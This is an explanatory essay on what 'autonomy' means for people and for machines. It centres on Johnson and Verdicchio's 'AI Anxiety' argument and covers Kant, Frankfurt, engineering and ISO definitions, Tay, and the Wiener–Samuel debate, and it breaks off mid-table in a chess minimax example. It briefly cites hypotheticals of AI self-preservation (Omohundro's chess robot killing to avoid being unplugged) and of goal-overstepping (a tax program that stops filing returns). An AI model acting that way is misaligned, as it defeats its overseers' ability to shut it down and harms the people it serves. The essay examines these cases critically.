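# Machine Autonomy, Human Autonomy and the Fear of Autonomous AI

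## Two meanings of autonomy and the claim that they are confused

Autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself. Philosophers attribute it to people, who can decide and act for their own reasons. Engineers use the same word for machines, such as cars, drones and share-trading programs, that work without a person stepping in. Both uses appear in public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), where people often worry that an "autonomous" machine will escape human control.

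In *AI Anxiety* (2017), Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo argued that much of this worry rests on misunderstanding, and that confusing the two meanings of autonomy is one of its main sources. They did not think AI was harmless, but they argued that people fear the wrong thing, partly because of the word "autonomy".

### Autonomy in a person

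"Autonomy" combines the Greek words *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), so an autonomous being is literally one that gives itself its law. "Automatic" shares *autos* but not *nomos*, and a thing can operate by itself without governing itself. *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* (Chiodo, 2021) traces "automatic" and related words to a Greek verb for acting offhand or at random, and notes that the Greeks had a goddess of chance, Automatia. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel, 2024) instead connects the ending of "automaton" with movement.

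For Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher who put autonomy at the centre of ethics, an autonomous person lives under laws that she gives herself but cannot drop at will. Those laws get their authority from her own reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* compares her to a self-governing country, whose citizens must obey laws that they or their representatives made. An occupied country also has laws, but a foreign power wrote them.

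In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but that "rational beings alone have the faculty of acting according to the conception of laws". Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, a longer article on the same theme, illustrate the contrast with leaves and promises. A leaf turns toward the sun under a law of nature it has no notion of, whereas a person who keeps a promise has the rule in mind and chooses to follow it. If she keeps her word only to protect her reputation, her rule depends on that wish, and she would have no reason to follow it if she stopped caring about her good name. Kant called this heteronomy, meaning law from elsewhere. She acts autonomously when she keeps her word because she could will that everyone do the same.

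Commentators have long objected that even if a free will must follow a law of its own making, Kant has not shown why that law must be the moral law rather than, for instance, a rule of taking efficient means to one's ends. Kant also denied that anyone can know that the will is free. He claimed that a person deciding what to do has to proceed as if the decision began with her, and that this is enough to hold her to moral principles. The human side of the comparison with machines is therefore less secure than it looks. On Kant's own account, autonomy belongs to a standpoint that people take up when they deliberate and when they hold one another to account, so nobody can find it by inspecting a brain.

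The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered an account that doesn't involve a moral law. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) examines how a person's desires relate to one another. Pomona College's teaching notes on the paper give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes that she didn't. Her craving is a first-order desire, a desire to do something. Her wish is a second-order desire, a desire about another desire. If she also wants her desire to abstain to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. When she smokes anyway, nobody has forced her, and in a plain sense she is doing what she wants. But she hasn't acted on the desire she wanted to act on, so for Frankfurt her will is not free.

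Frankfurt calls a creature a *wanton* if it has desires but no preference about which of them it acts on. He put all nonhuman animals and young children in this class, along with some adults. A wanton may reason well and find clever ways to get what it wants without ever caring what it wants. On this view, intelligence alone does not make something a person, so a program is not a person just because it is very good at something.

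The obvious objection is that the smoker's wish to quit may be no more her own than the craving, perhaps because a domineering parent drilled it into her. She would then need a third-order desire to back the wish, a fourth to back the third, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) covers this regress and the attempts to stop it, most of which add a condition about how the person came by her higher-order desires. Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person identifies *wholeheartedly* with some of her desires, as Scanlon observes in an essay on his work. Other philosophers drop endorsement and define autonomy as a set of competences, above all the capacity to respond to reasons. A machine could presumably pass a test of competence more easily than Kant's test or Frankfurt's, so anyone who claims that no machine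 could be autonomous in the human sense should specify which of these senses they mean.

### Why responsibility comes with it

Nobody blames a leaf, because blame presupposes someone who could have taken a rule into account. Kant's own example, which Chiodo discusses, was a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that moves by itself once someone has wound it up. Kant wrote that if human freedom amounted to no more than that, there could be no moral law and no "imputation", meaning that nobody could charge a deed to the person who did it.

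Frankfurt thought responsibility requires less freedom. He imagined a drug addict who is delighted with his addiction. The addict would crave the drug whatever he thought about it, so he lacks free will. But he takes it out of a desire he endorses, so Frankfurt holds him responsible. Both philosophers still look for the source of the action in the person's own will.

Ordinary law and morality use a rougher notion of autonomy, which covers most adults and leaves out young children, whom others look after and decide for. Johnson and Verdicchio likewise hold that only autonomous beings can be expected to conform their behaviour to rules and laws. Calling a machine autonomous in the human sense would therefore make it a candidate for blame, and might excuse its makers. Chiodo suspects that this is part of the word's appeal, and that people want technological scapegoats for decisions they would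 rather not take responsibility for. Her support for this is a reading of philosophical texts and some anecdotes from university life, such as a search engine that kept showing the wrong employer for her, so her claim about motives is only a suggestion.

Engineers mean much less when they call a machine autonomous. They mean that it selects its course of action at run time (while it operates, rather than when its code is written), without human intervention and in response to its surroundings, and that its designers cannot fully predict what it will do. This definition doesn't require the machine to have reasons, want anything, or be responsible for the result.

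### The argument of "AI Anxiety"

Johnson and Verdicchio were writing after Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned in public that AI could get out of control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had described a machine that improves itself, plans in secret and finally strikes against humanity. Johnson and Verdicchio found many of these warnings alarmist and looked for the mistakes behind them. The mistake about autonomy goes like this:

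1. Someone who does not know how computers work hears that a machine is autonomous.
2. She thinks of the autonomy that people have, and so pictures an entity with free will and with interests of its own, which it weighs when it decides what to do.
3. She infers that programming cannot hold such an entity to specified behaviour. (Something that chooses freely can choose to disobey.)
4. She becomes afraid of what it will do.

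Johnson and Verdicchio describe the fear at the end of this chain in two slightly different ways. In *AI Anxiety*, people fear entities that will behave unpredictably. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, they fear entities that will behave unpredictably in ways that serve their own interests. The difference matters because unpredictability is already part of the engineers' definition, and Johnson and Verdicchio accept that programmers cannot always know in advance what their programs will do. So a person who fears a machine just because its makers cannot foresee its behaviour has not confused the two meanings of autonomy. She may be wrong about how far that behaviour could depart from what they expect, but that is a question about hardware and code. She confuses the two meanings when she supposes that the machine has interests of its own.

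They accept "autonomous" as shorthand, because computer operations are complicated and a metaphor saves time. They object when people forget that it is a metaphor, and they accuse specialists as well as the public of doing so. Their main example is a chess-playing robot, imagined by the AI theorist Steve Omohundro, that kills to avoid being unplugged. In their view, Omohundro took words such as "drive" and "self-protection", which have a clear meaning for animals, and applied them to a machine as if they meant the same thing there.

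Johnson and Verdicchio trace misplaced fear of AI to three sources, including confusion about autonomy and what they call *sociotechnical blindness*, the habit of discussing AI as if no people designed, deployed or maintained it. A program on its own is lines of code and changes nothing in the world. A share-trading program matters because people installed it in a stock exchange, companies back the shares, and everyone involved treats its outputs as purchases and sales. The program and these people, companies and practices together form a sociotechnical system. They argue that imagining AI carrying on without humans is like imagining a world stock exchange where bots keep trading after everybody has lost interest in money.

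That argument works well against stories in which the humans vanish, but much less well against a story in which they remain involved and lose control anyway. Johnson and Verdicchio more or less grant this, writing that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control" and that people will lose more by switching it off as they come to depend on it more. Sociotechnical blindness is a good reason to look for the people in any account of a dangerous machine, but finding them does not make the machine safe.

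The remaining source is a mistaken picture of technological development. Writers about the future skip the steps leading to their imagined endpoint, usually a superintelligent machine. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that those steps would require enormous technical leaps and many decisions about what to fund, what to build and where to install it. No endpoint follows from the nature of computation alone. They concede that human decisions will be further removed from the moment of action as machines become more capable, but people will still have made those decisions.

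That claim is true, but it settles less than *Reframing AI Discourse* seems to suggest. Many people can each make a defensible decision and together produce an outcome that none of them chose. The paper also called the robots of the futurists impossible with the computing of the day "and for the foreseeable future". This was a forecast made in 2017, and the definitions of autonomy do not support it.

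Johnson and Verdicchio argue that people should fear the humans who invest in AI, design it, build it into institutions, and decide when it has been tested enough. The large promised benefits create a strong temptation to be negligent. People's interests also differ, so AI will probably serve some people at the expense of others. Johnson and Verdicchio's advice is to "follow the humans", an adaptation of the political maxim "follow the money".

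Pursuit's *‘I think I have AI anxiety’*, a recent article from the University of Melbourne, discusses Moltbook, a platform whose owners marketed it as a social network for AI agents. The agents' odd and disturbing exchanges drew wide comment, much of it resembling science fiction. Meanwhile, according to Reuters, a security flaw had exposed private messages, thousands of email addresses and more than a million credentials. Anyone who followed the advice and looked at what the humans were doing would have focused on this flaw first.

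### A claim about concepts and a claim about causes

Johnson and Verdicchio do not separate two claims that need different kinds of support, and either could be true without the other. The first is the conceptual claim that human autonomy and computational autonomy are different. The second is the empirical claim that people confuse them and that this confusion makes people afraid.

The conceptual claim is sound if it is about definitions. Suppose a night watchman works alone, decides what to do as the night goes on, and is never interrupted, and his employer cannot fully predict his rounds. He meets the engineers' definition of autonomy, and so would a fox. A fox does not meet Kant's definition, so the two definitions are not equivalent.

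The watchman, however, is autonomous in both senses, so meeting the thin definition does not rule out meeting the rich one. Johnson and Verdicchio acknowledge that computationalists, who hold that human mental processes are computations, would expect a computer to be able to reproduce them, at least in theory. They write that nobody has proved computationalism or entirely refuted it. Even so, they argue, people would always have to decide to treat a computational state as equivalent to human autonomy. That seems right about the use of the word, but it does not follow that the decision could not be right or wrong. Spiegel goes further and regards the boundary between autonomy and automatism as fluid, because learning programs operate more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does. The thin definition already covers that independence, though, and more of it brings a machine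 no closer to acting on reasons of its own. Spiegel also sees no evidence so far of an AI that is autonomous in the sense of being responsible. The safest version of the conceptual claim is therefore that calling a machine autonomous in the engineers' sense gives no reason to think it autonomous in Kant's or Frankfurt's.

The empirical claim is much less secure, at least as it stood in 2017. Johnson and Verdicchio describe what non-experts think but report no survey or experiment. The texts they examine most closely are by specialists such as Omohundro, who did not get their ideas from news reports that use the word "autonomous".

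Some engineers expect the public to misread the term "autonomous." Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022) quotes an interviewee, Nicols, who explained that J3016, the standard that classifies automated driving, has deprecated the term from the start because people could take it to imply something like self-governance. His explanation is evidence of what engineers worry about, but it does not show what the public believes, let alone what it fears.

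The misreading might not produce fear. Spiegel thinks that the ambiguity of words like "autonomy" can feed hope and complacency as well as fear, which is plausible because a person who credits a car with human judgement may trust it too much. Fear of AI also has sources unrelated to the word. *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* (Lemay, Basnet and Doleck, 2020) examined the correlates of AI anxiety and concluded that it runs along a spectrum, with the real and immediate effects of automation playing a part as well as popular images of killer robots. Such correlations cannot show whether confusion about autonomy causes any of this anxiety. Testing that would require experiments in which only some people hear a machine described as autonomous.

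Suppose such experiments came out entirely in Johnson and Verdicchio's favour. People's fear would then have a bad origin, and it could still be correct. Someone may be afraid of a dog because she takes it for a wolf, and the dog may bite. To show that a particular fear is *misplaced*, one has to look at the particular machine, at what it can do and at who is in charge of it. Four questions help with that:

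1. What does "autonomous" mean here? It may mean only that nobody intervenes at run time, or the speaker may be hinting at a will.
2. What could the makers predict? They may have known the range of possible behaviour without knowing the particular move, or they may have missed the range as well.
3. What in the machine resembles choice? A random number, a search through alternatives and a plan written out in words are very different things to find there.
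4. What does the fear rest on? If it would survive after everyone had stopped crediting the machine with free will and interests of its own, confusion about autonomy does not explain it.

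## A trading program and a robot vacuum cleaner: what autonomy means in a machine

A toaster works without help once someone has started it, as every automatic machine does, but nobody calls it autonomous. So an autonomous machine must have something that a merely automatic one lacks. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio work out what that is from a few small machines, beginning with a program that has no sensors or moving parts.

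### Settling the course while the program runs

A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help while it runs, so it would be autonomous if autonomy were only the absence of human intervention. Johnson and Verdicchio think that can't be right, because the programmer settled every step when she wrote the code. The output will be the same on any computer on any day.

They compare it with a trading agent, a program that connects to a server, compares companies by criteria in its code and buys shares in the best one. In case two companies tie, the designers could make the program message its user and wait for an answer, or give it a rule for breaking ties. The rule might be to choose the company whose name comes first in the alphabet, the older company, or one picked at random. In every version the purchase depends on data that arrive after the programmer has finished her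 work. But the version that messages the user also depends on the user, so Johnson and Verdicchio count it as less autonomous.

This is why the run-time definition requires more than the absence of human intervention. The machine's course must also depend on its surroundings.

The contrast with the prime-number program is less sharp than it looks. The alphabetical rule is fixed in the trading agent's code, just as the procedure for finding primes is fixed in the other program's. Only the source of the input differs. If the prime-number program first read a number from a web page and then printed that many primes, its behavior would depend on conditions at run time, with nobody intervening, but it would hardly be a different kind of program.

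Johnson and Verdicchio can accept this because they treat autonomy as a matter of degree, as does IEEE's *Autonomy*, a topic page from the engineers' professional body. The altered program would have very little autonomy. A drawback of this view is that an airbag has some too. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, excludes airbags and fire alarms, which have long worked without human control. It reserves the word for systems whose tasks are so complex that nobody can program a response to every situation in advance. This is closer to ordinary speech, but it doesn't specify how complex a task has to be.

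### Sensors and moving parts

The trading agent takes in and puts out digital data. A thermostat also has a sensor, which turns the temperature of a room into numbers. A robot has both sensors and actuators, the parts through which it changes the world, such as wheels, arms or weapons. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that each addition tends to widen a machine's autonomy, and illustrate this with a garden-watering device.

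If the device runs on a timer, its owners have to switch it off after heavy rain and turn it on by hand in a heatwave. A soil moisture sensor relieves them of both jobs. With wheels and arms, the device could visit every garden in the area, check the soil, and carry water or turn on a nearby tap. Each new part needs more code, since a sensor is useless until the program uses its readings.

Independence from people and range of action both increase in this example. Johnson and Verdicchio put them on a single scale, so that a machine is more autonomous the less intervention it needs and the wider its scope. But one can increase without the other. The moisture sensor saves the owners work without giving the device any new actions, and a remote-controlled digger can do many things but has no independence. It is unclear whether the scale would rank a fixed sprinkler that never needs attention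 above or below a roaming robot that messages its owner twice a day.

### What people would need to know

People pay less attention to a machine that needs less help, and so they know less about what it will do next. The owners of the roaming robot may notice that it has gone and guess, correctly, that it is watering someone else's garden. They can't tell whose, because they haven't seen the readings that sent it there. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that prediction takes information, and that machines differ in the information it takes. For the prime-number program the code is enough. For other machines a person may lack any of the following:

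- **The rule.** Someone who doesn't know how the trading agent breaks ties can't foresee its purchase, even if the rule is as simple as alphabetical order.
- **The starting value.** A pseudo-random number generator applies a mathematical function to a starting value, or seed, which it usually takes from the computer's clock. Its own designer can't predict the output without knowing the millisecond at which the program started.
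- **The surroundings.** Anyone who applied the agent's criteria to the same market data could say in advance which company it would buy. Hardly anyone has all of those data at the right moment.
- **The outcome of a quantum event.** Some generators send single particles of light at a half-mirror and record which of two ways each one goes, as a 0 or a 1. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that no human can predict this.

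(People can also have all the information and still be unable to predict the result, because the calculation is too long to do beforehand. That is the situation with game-playing programs.)

A small example shows how much depends on the starting value. Suppose the trading agent breaks ties with the rule

next = (5 × seed + 3) mod 16

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. Results from 0 to 7 buy the first company and results from 8 to 15 buy the second. With a seed of 7, the sum is 38 and the remainder is 6, so the agent buys the first company. With a seed of 8, the sum is 43 and the remainder is 11, so it buys the second. If the seed comes from a clock that counts milliseconds, starting the program one millisecond later can switch the purchase.

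Someone who knows the rule and the seed can do this in her head, but with the rule alone she can do no better than a coin toss, because eight of the sixteen possible seeds lead to the first company and eight to the second. If the program uses each result as its next seed, she needs to see only one result to work out the later ones. A 6 leads to 1, then to 8, 11 and 10, and the whole sequence repeats after sixteen draws. The purchases look like free choices only to someone who doesn't know the seed, and the machine does the same thing whoever is watching.

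Johnson and Verdicchio write that unpredictability derives from the limitations of users and observers. This is an odd way to describe the half-mirror, since by their own account no observer could predict its outcome, however much she knew. The oddity matters little, because the half-mirror doesn't make the trading agent more autonomous by their definition. An agent that breaks ties alphabetically is easier to predict but just as independent of people at run time.

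Engineers often put chance into a machine on purpose. Johnson and Verdicchio describe an experiment in which Google trained robotic arms to open a door. The code guided each arm roughly through the right movements and, on every attempt, added a small random number to the settings for the positions of its parts. The system then stored the movements that worked best. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that the variation in ChatGPT's answers is no sign of independent agency, because its developers deliberately built in random parameters. That seems right about the variation, but a chatbot's developers could remove the randomness and still not know how it would answer a question that nobody had yet typed in.

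Ignorance of the surroundings may be the hardest kind to cure in practice, because the surroundings include other machines. Walsh, Mahesh and Trumbach (2021) point out in *Autonomy in AI Systems* that many software agents together change their environment into one that did not exist when they were designed. A trader might know her own program's rule, seed and data and still not know how a thousand other programs will react to its orders. Walsh and colleagues mention the American stock market crash of 1987, which people blamed partly on program trading. Regulators responded by limiting automated trading when the major indexes move too far.

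### Two limits, and the case of Tay

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that two things limit this unpredictability. Designers decide what kinds of input a machine can receive, so a device with a temperature sensor but no light sensor will not respond to light. The machine can also do only what its actuators and programmed operations allow. In their example, the owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can't predict its path across the floor, because the path depends on what its sensors register and on calculations she has never seen. She can still be confident that it won't climb the walls or fly, because it doesn't have the parts. Johnson and Verdicchio add that someone who read its code and found no operation for computing the square root of 2 could be sure that the Roomba would never compute it.

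The claim about code is weaker than the claim about parts. Anyone can see that a vacuum cleaner has no wings, but simple operations in code combine into others that nobody listed. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) print a short program that finds square roots using only ordinary arithmetic. To find the square root of *x*, it starts with the guess *z* = 1 and keeps replacing *z* with *z* − (*z*² − *x*)/(2*z*). For the square root of 2, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142. A reader searching that code for a square-root operation would find only subtraction, multiplication and division. Johnson and Verdicchio's claim still holds if the reader works out everything the operations can do together, but that is much harder than checking for wings.

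They also argue that a machine's behavior stays within limits even when it learns. They imagine a future Roomba with a camera and a sensor that detects when an object is too big and likely to clog it. The program compares each new object with stored pictures of earlier ones to learn which ones to steer around. Its owner could teach it to avoid other objects by giving it negative feedback, for example after it sucked up a piece of Lego. The manufacturer would not know what any particular Roomba had learned to avoid, but would know that it was still a vacuum cleaner that goes around some things and sucks up others.

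Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, is a harder case. It learned from the people who wrote to it, and when it picked up racial slurs and began to tweet them, Microsoft took it offline. Johnson and Verdicchio call this an extreme case of unpredictable results, but observe that only the content of the tweets was unpredictable. Tay did not learn a new kind of action, such as using internet banking. They also think its designers might have avoided the slurs by testing for them or by watching Tay more carefully when it first went live.

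This defence of the limits is correct but offers little comfort. Tay only posted messages, and those messages caused all the harm. The trading programs of 1987 likewise only bought and sold. A limit is less reassuring the more damage a machine can do within it. A vacuum cleaner can't do much with its wheels and brushes, but a public message can contain a threat or a false rumour that a bank is about to fail.

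A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* lists the ways a software agent acts on its environment: it displays things on a screen, writes files and sends packets of data over a network. Posting a tweet and logging in to a bank both involve sending packets. So Tay presumably had the "part" it needed for internet banking, whereas a Roomba lacks the parts it needs to fly, and only Tay's programming confined it to Twitter. The limits on what a networked program can do are mostly in its code, which is harder to inspect than the hardware that limits a robot.

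The limit on inputs loosens in the same way. Walsh and colleagues imagine a shop's stock-control program that runs short of customer data, searches a list of other sources and obtains records from credit bureaus. Its designers decided that its input would arrive over a network, but that rules out very little. The attack by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 raises the question of whether either limit still restricts programs with general software tools very much.

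### Other definitions, other rankings

Other engineers define autonomy differently, and some of their definitions would reverse Johnson and Verdicchio's ranking of two machines.

Russell and Norvig call a system "autonomous to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". They note that the word has also come to mean roughly "not under the immediate control of a human", which is a weaker sense than theirs. They explain their sense with a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. If the manufacturer had foreseen the trip and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment, the clock would show the correct time without anyone touching it, but the intelligence would seem to be the manufacturer's. Their other example is a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through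 the motions of plugging the nest. Nobody is controlling the beetle, but it lacks autonomy in their sense because evolution built in an assumption that the beetle's experience does not correct.

They apply the same standard to a chess program that looks up every move in a table with an entry for each possible sequence of observations. The table would need about 35 to the power of 100 entries, so nobody could build it. If somebody did, the program would have "no autonomy at all", since its designer would already have worked out every best move. Under the run-time definition, however, the program seems to qualify as autonomous, because it selects each move during the game, without help, in response to its opponent's last move. Anyone who objects that the program's moves were fixed in advance has to say the same about the choices of the trading agent that breaks ties alphabetically.

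Russell and Norvig are not entirely consistent here. In the same chapter, they say an agent lacks autonomy if it doesn't need to pay attention to what it perceives, but the table-driven program must do so to find the right entry. Their verdict makes sense only if autonomy requires learning, so that experience changes how a machine responds. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* makes this explicit, using the example of a vacuum cleaner that learns to foresee where and when dirt will appear. It also states that a rational agent's behaviour can become "effectively independent" of its prior knowledge after enough experience. That fits awkwardly with Johnson and Verdicchio's confidence in the boundaries that designers set, although learning doesn't remove physical limits such as those set by the machine's wheels.

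The two approaches can give different answers about which of two vacuum cleaners is more autonomous. Suppose one follows fixed rules and cleans an office for months with nobody present. The other learns where dirt collects and adjusts its route, but waits for its owner's permission before it enters each room. Johnson and Verdicchio would rank the unattended machine higher, while Russell and Norvig would favor the one that learns.

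Most roboticists would side with Johnson and Verdicchio, to judge by Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*. They reviewed 500 papers and found that 238 used "autonomous" or a related word only as a label for a robot. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of these defined autonomy by how little a human operator is involved at run time. Kim and colleagues call this *operational* autonomy and distinguish it from five other forms:

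- *intentional* autonomy, the degree to which the robot's behaviour is directed at a goal that it represents internally
- *shared* autonomy, the degree to which operator and robot are both involved in this goal-directed way
- *non-deterministic* autonomy, the degree to which nobody specified the robot's behaviour before run time
- *cognitive* autonomy, the degree to which the robot does things like reasoning and making decisions
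- *physical* autonomy, the degree to which it takes physical action, which a cage or a short battery life would reduce

A machine can have a lot of one kind of autonomy and little of another. A Roomba can clean its assigned area with no operator. A robot that wanders at random can also operate alone, but if it represents no goal, it has no intentional autonomy. A robot that heads steadily for one spot because its programmers specified its behaviour in detail has plenty of intentional autonomy but little of the non-deterministic kind. A drone swarm is typically strongly goal-directed, but its operator is heavily involved.

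Kim and colleagues admit they don't know how to measure non-deterministic autonomy. One could count the "if" statements in the code, but the program would still determine what the robot does in a given context, no matter how many it contained. The run-time definition has the same problem, because it also depends on how much of the machine's behavior its programmers left open.

International standards also differ on what autonomy means. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines it as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention, and ISO has kept that wording in a draft revision. A robot vacuum cleaner easily meets this definition. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a joint standard with the International Electrotechnical Commission, calls a system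 autonomous only if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal "without external intervention, control or oversight". It classes a system that merely functions without human intervention as "automated". The standard also has an entry for heteronomy, Kant's word for being governed by a law from outside oneself, and applies the term to systems that operate under outside control.

Four of the machines fare very differently under these tests:

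| Machine | Settles its course at run time | Learns from experience | Needs no operator | Can change its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime-number program | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chess program with a complete table of moves | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Unattended vacuum cleaner with fixed rules | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Learning vacuum cleaner that waits for permission | Partly | Yes | No | No |

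bidt points out that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others under which people set the goal in advance, among them one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Rehak explains how the more modest usage arose. On an assembly line, engineers fix both the goal and the steps towards it, and they began to call a machine autonomous when it had more flexibility about the steps. He would therefore prefer to call self-driving cars automated.

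Walsh and colleagues describe an intermediate case, which they call objective autonomy. People give a machine a broad goal, and it sets its own narrower objectives to meet it. In their invented example, a tax-planning program told to minimise tax payments might decide to stop filing tax returns. The trading agent lacks objective autonomy because it cannot choose what counts as a good company. It does have what they call decision autonomy, because it can make a purchase without anyone's approval.

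Johnson and Verdicchio therefore oversimplify slightly when they describe specialists as meaning little by "autonomous" and the public as reading too much into it. Their description fits most of the robotics papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed. But a person who heard that a machine was autonomous, and imagined it replacing the goal it was built for with another, would have understood the word exactly as ISO/IEC defines it, though she would be wrong to think that a Roomba can do this.

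## Checkers, chess and Go programs that surprised their makers

A chess program can work without sensors, random numbers or a feed of outside data. Its author can read everything it uses, both the code and the board. Unlike the owner of a roaming garden robot, she has all the facts, but she may still have no idea what the program will play.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In 1843, a century before electronic computers, Ada Lovelace argued against reading much into a machine's results. The English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed but never built a mechanical computer called the Analytical Engine. In her notes on it, Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Johnson and Verdicchio use the label "Lovelace objection" for any claim of the form "computers can do many things, but not X".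 Her own remark is narrower because it concerns where a machine's results come from, and it could apply even to a machine that did everything people do.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). If she meant that a machine can never surprise anyone, he wrote, she was wrong, because machines often surprised him. He admitted that this was largely because he hadn't calculated what to expect, or had done so in a hurry. But he thought the opposite view wrongly assumed that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A student who has just learned the axioms of geometry doesn't yet know Pythagoras' theorem, although it follows from them. In the same way, a programmer can know every line of a program without knowing what it will do.

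Turing expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act on his part and did the machine no credit. He answered that the same would be true of a surprise from a book or another person. This seems right, but surprise depends on what the observer had worked out beforehand, so it can't show that the machine originated anything in Lovelace's sense.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

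The dispute became more practical once a program could beat its author. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent about twenty years on a checkers program that improved with experience. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, it began beating him "quite early on".

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in. People took this to mean that a machine must always remain under its makers' control, and so they dismissed the danger. Wiener used IBM's checkers-playing machines as his counterexample, and explained how they learned:

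1. The programmer lists factors that matter in a position, such as the value of the pieces gained or lost and their mobility, and gives each one a numerical weight.
2. The program scores its possible moves by these weights and plays the one with the highest score.
3. From time to time it stops playing and goes through the record of past games, looking for the weights that best separate the games won from the games lost.
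4. It goes back to playing with the new weights.

Suppose one move wins a piece but costs four points of mobility, and another wins nothing but gains five points of mobility. If a piece counts 1 and a point of mobility 0.1, the first move scores 0.6 and the second 0.5, so the program takes the piece. If the program raises the weight of mobility to 0.3 after learning from past games, the scores become −0.2 and 1.5, and it leaves the piece alone. The programmer put both factors in the program, but she didn't choose the 0.3 and may not know about it.

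Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program was markedly better than its programmer. He concluded that these machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". Samuel still had some control, since he could stop his program, read its weights and change them. People could also explain some of its failings. Wiener attributed its clumsiness at finishing off an opponent to its use of the same weights throughout the game, which suited a crowded board better than an almost empty one.

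Samuel's loss to his checkers program is therefore poor evidence that it escaped his control. It shows that the program played better than he did, much as a crane can lift more than its builders can. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a monumental achievement for its day, but adds that it never lived up to its billing and left people with the false impression that checkers was a solved game.

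Wiener's better argument was that people who are able to stop a machine may not realize in time that they should. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they make eventually. But a machine works much faster than they do, and they may understand what it did only long after it has finished. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

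Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in an article subtitled "A Refutation". He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", as quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or derived from them by rules the programmer wrote. In his view, a program might one day rewrite those rules or design a better machine, but only if someone had first told it how. He thought that no extension of this process could give a machine a will of its own.

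Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than the word "refutation" suggests, because "put in" can mean two things. Samuel was right, even about learning programs, if it means that the code and data together determine every move. But if it means that somebody knew the result and entered it, he was wrong about his own program, since nobody entered its final weights. Wiener's argument required only that nobody had known and entered the result. He wrote loosely about a machine's "tactical intentions" and compared advanced machines to clever slaves who end up ruling their masters, but the bottle factory and the car can do damage without having a will.

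Samuel did not change his mind. Commenting on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) accused him of having developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also endorsed a line from the paper in which Wiener attributed the danger of machines to the human stupidity they embody, not to any independent purpose. Johnson and Verdicchio made much the same argument decades later. The bottle factory fits this argument well, because the owner's mistake was to ask for as many bottles as possible.

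Samuel wanted to calm a popular fear. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) connected it with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster, stories in which someone's creation overwhelms him. The belief that programmers must know what their programs will do was already becoming less common among specialists. Creative Computing (1977) printed a passage rejecting the conclusion that the programmer, "this astute gentleman", can accurately predict his program's behaviour.

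### Looking ahead

Samuel's program surprised him partly because it learned, but a program that doesn't learn can also surprise its author by calculating further than she can. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of computer chess, explains the standard method for chess programs, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1950.

The program lists its possible moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on. These moves form a branching tree in which each level is a half-move, meaning a move by one player. The program stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached. A simple scoring rule counts 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts Black's total from White's. The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that White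 always chooses the move that leads to the highest score and Black the move that leads to the lowest. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

Suppose material is level and White can either capture a knight with her queen or advance a pawn. Black has two replies to each move, and checkmate counts as 1,000 points.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score after Black's reply | Score after White's best answer |
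|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | Takes the queen | −6 | +1,000 (checkmate) |
| Queen takes knight | Moves the king to safety | +3 | +3 |
| Pawn advances | Takes a pawn | −1 | 0 |
| Pawn advances | Brings out a bishop | 0 | 0 |

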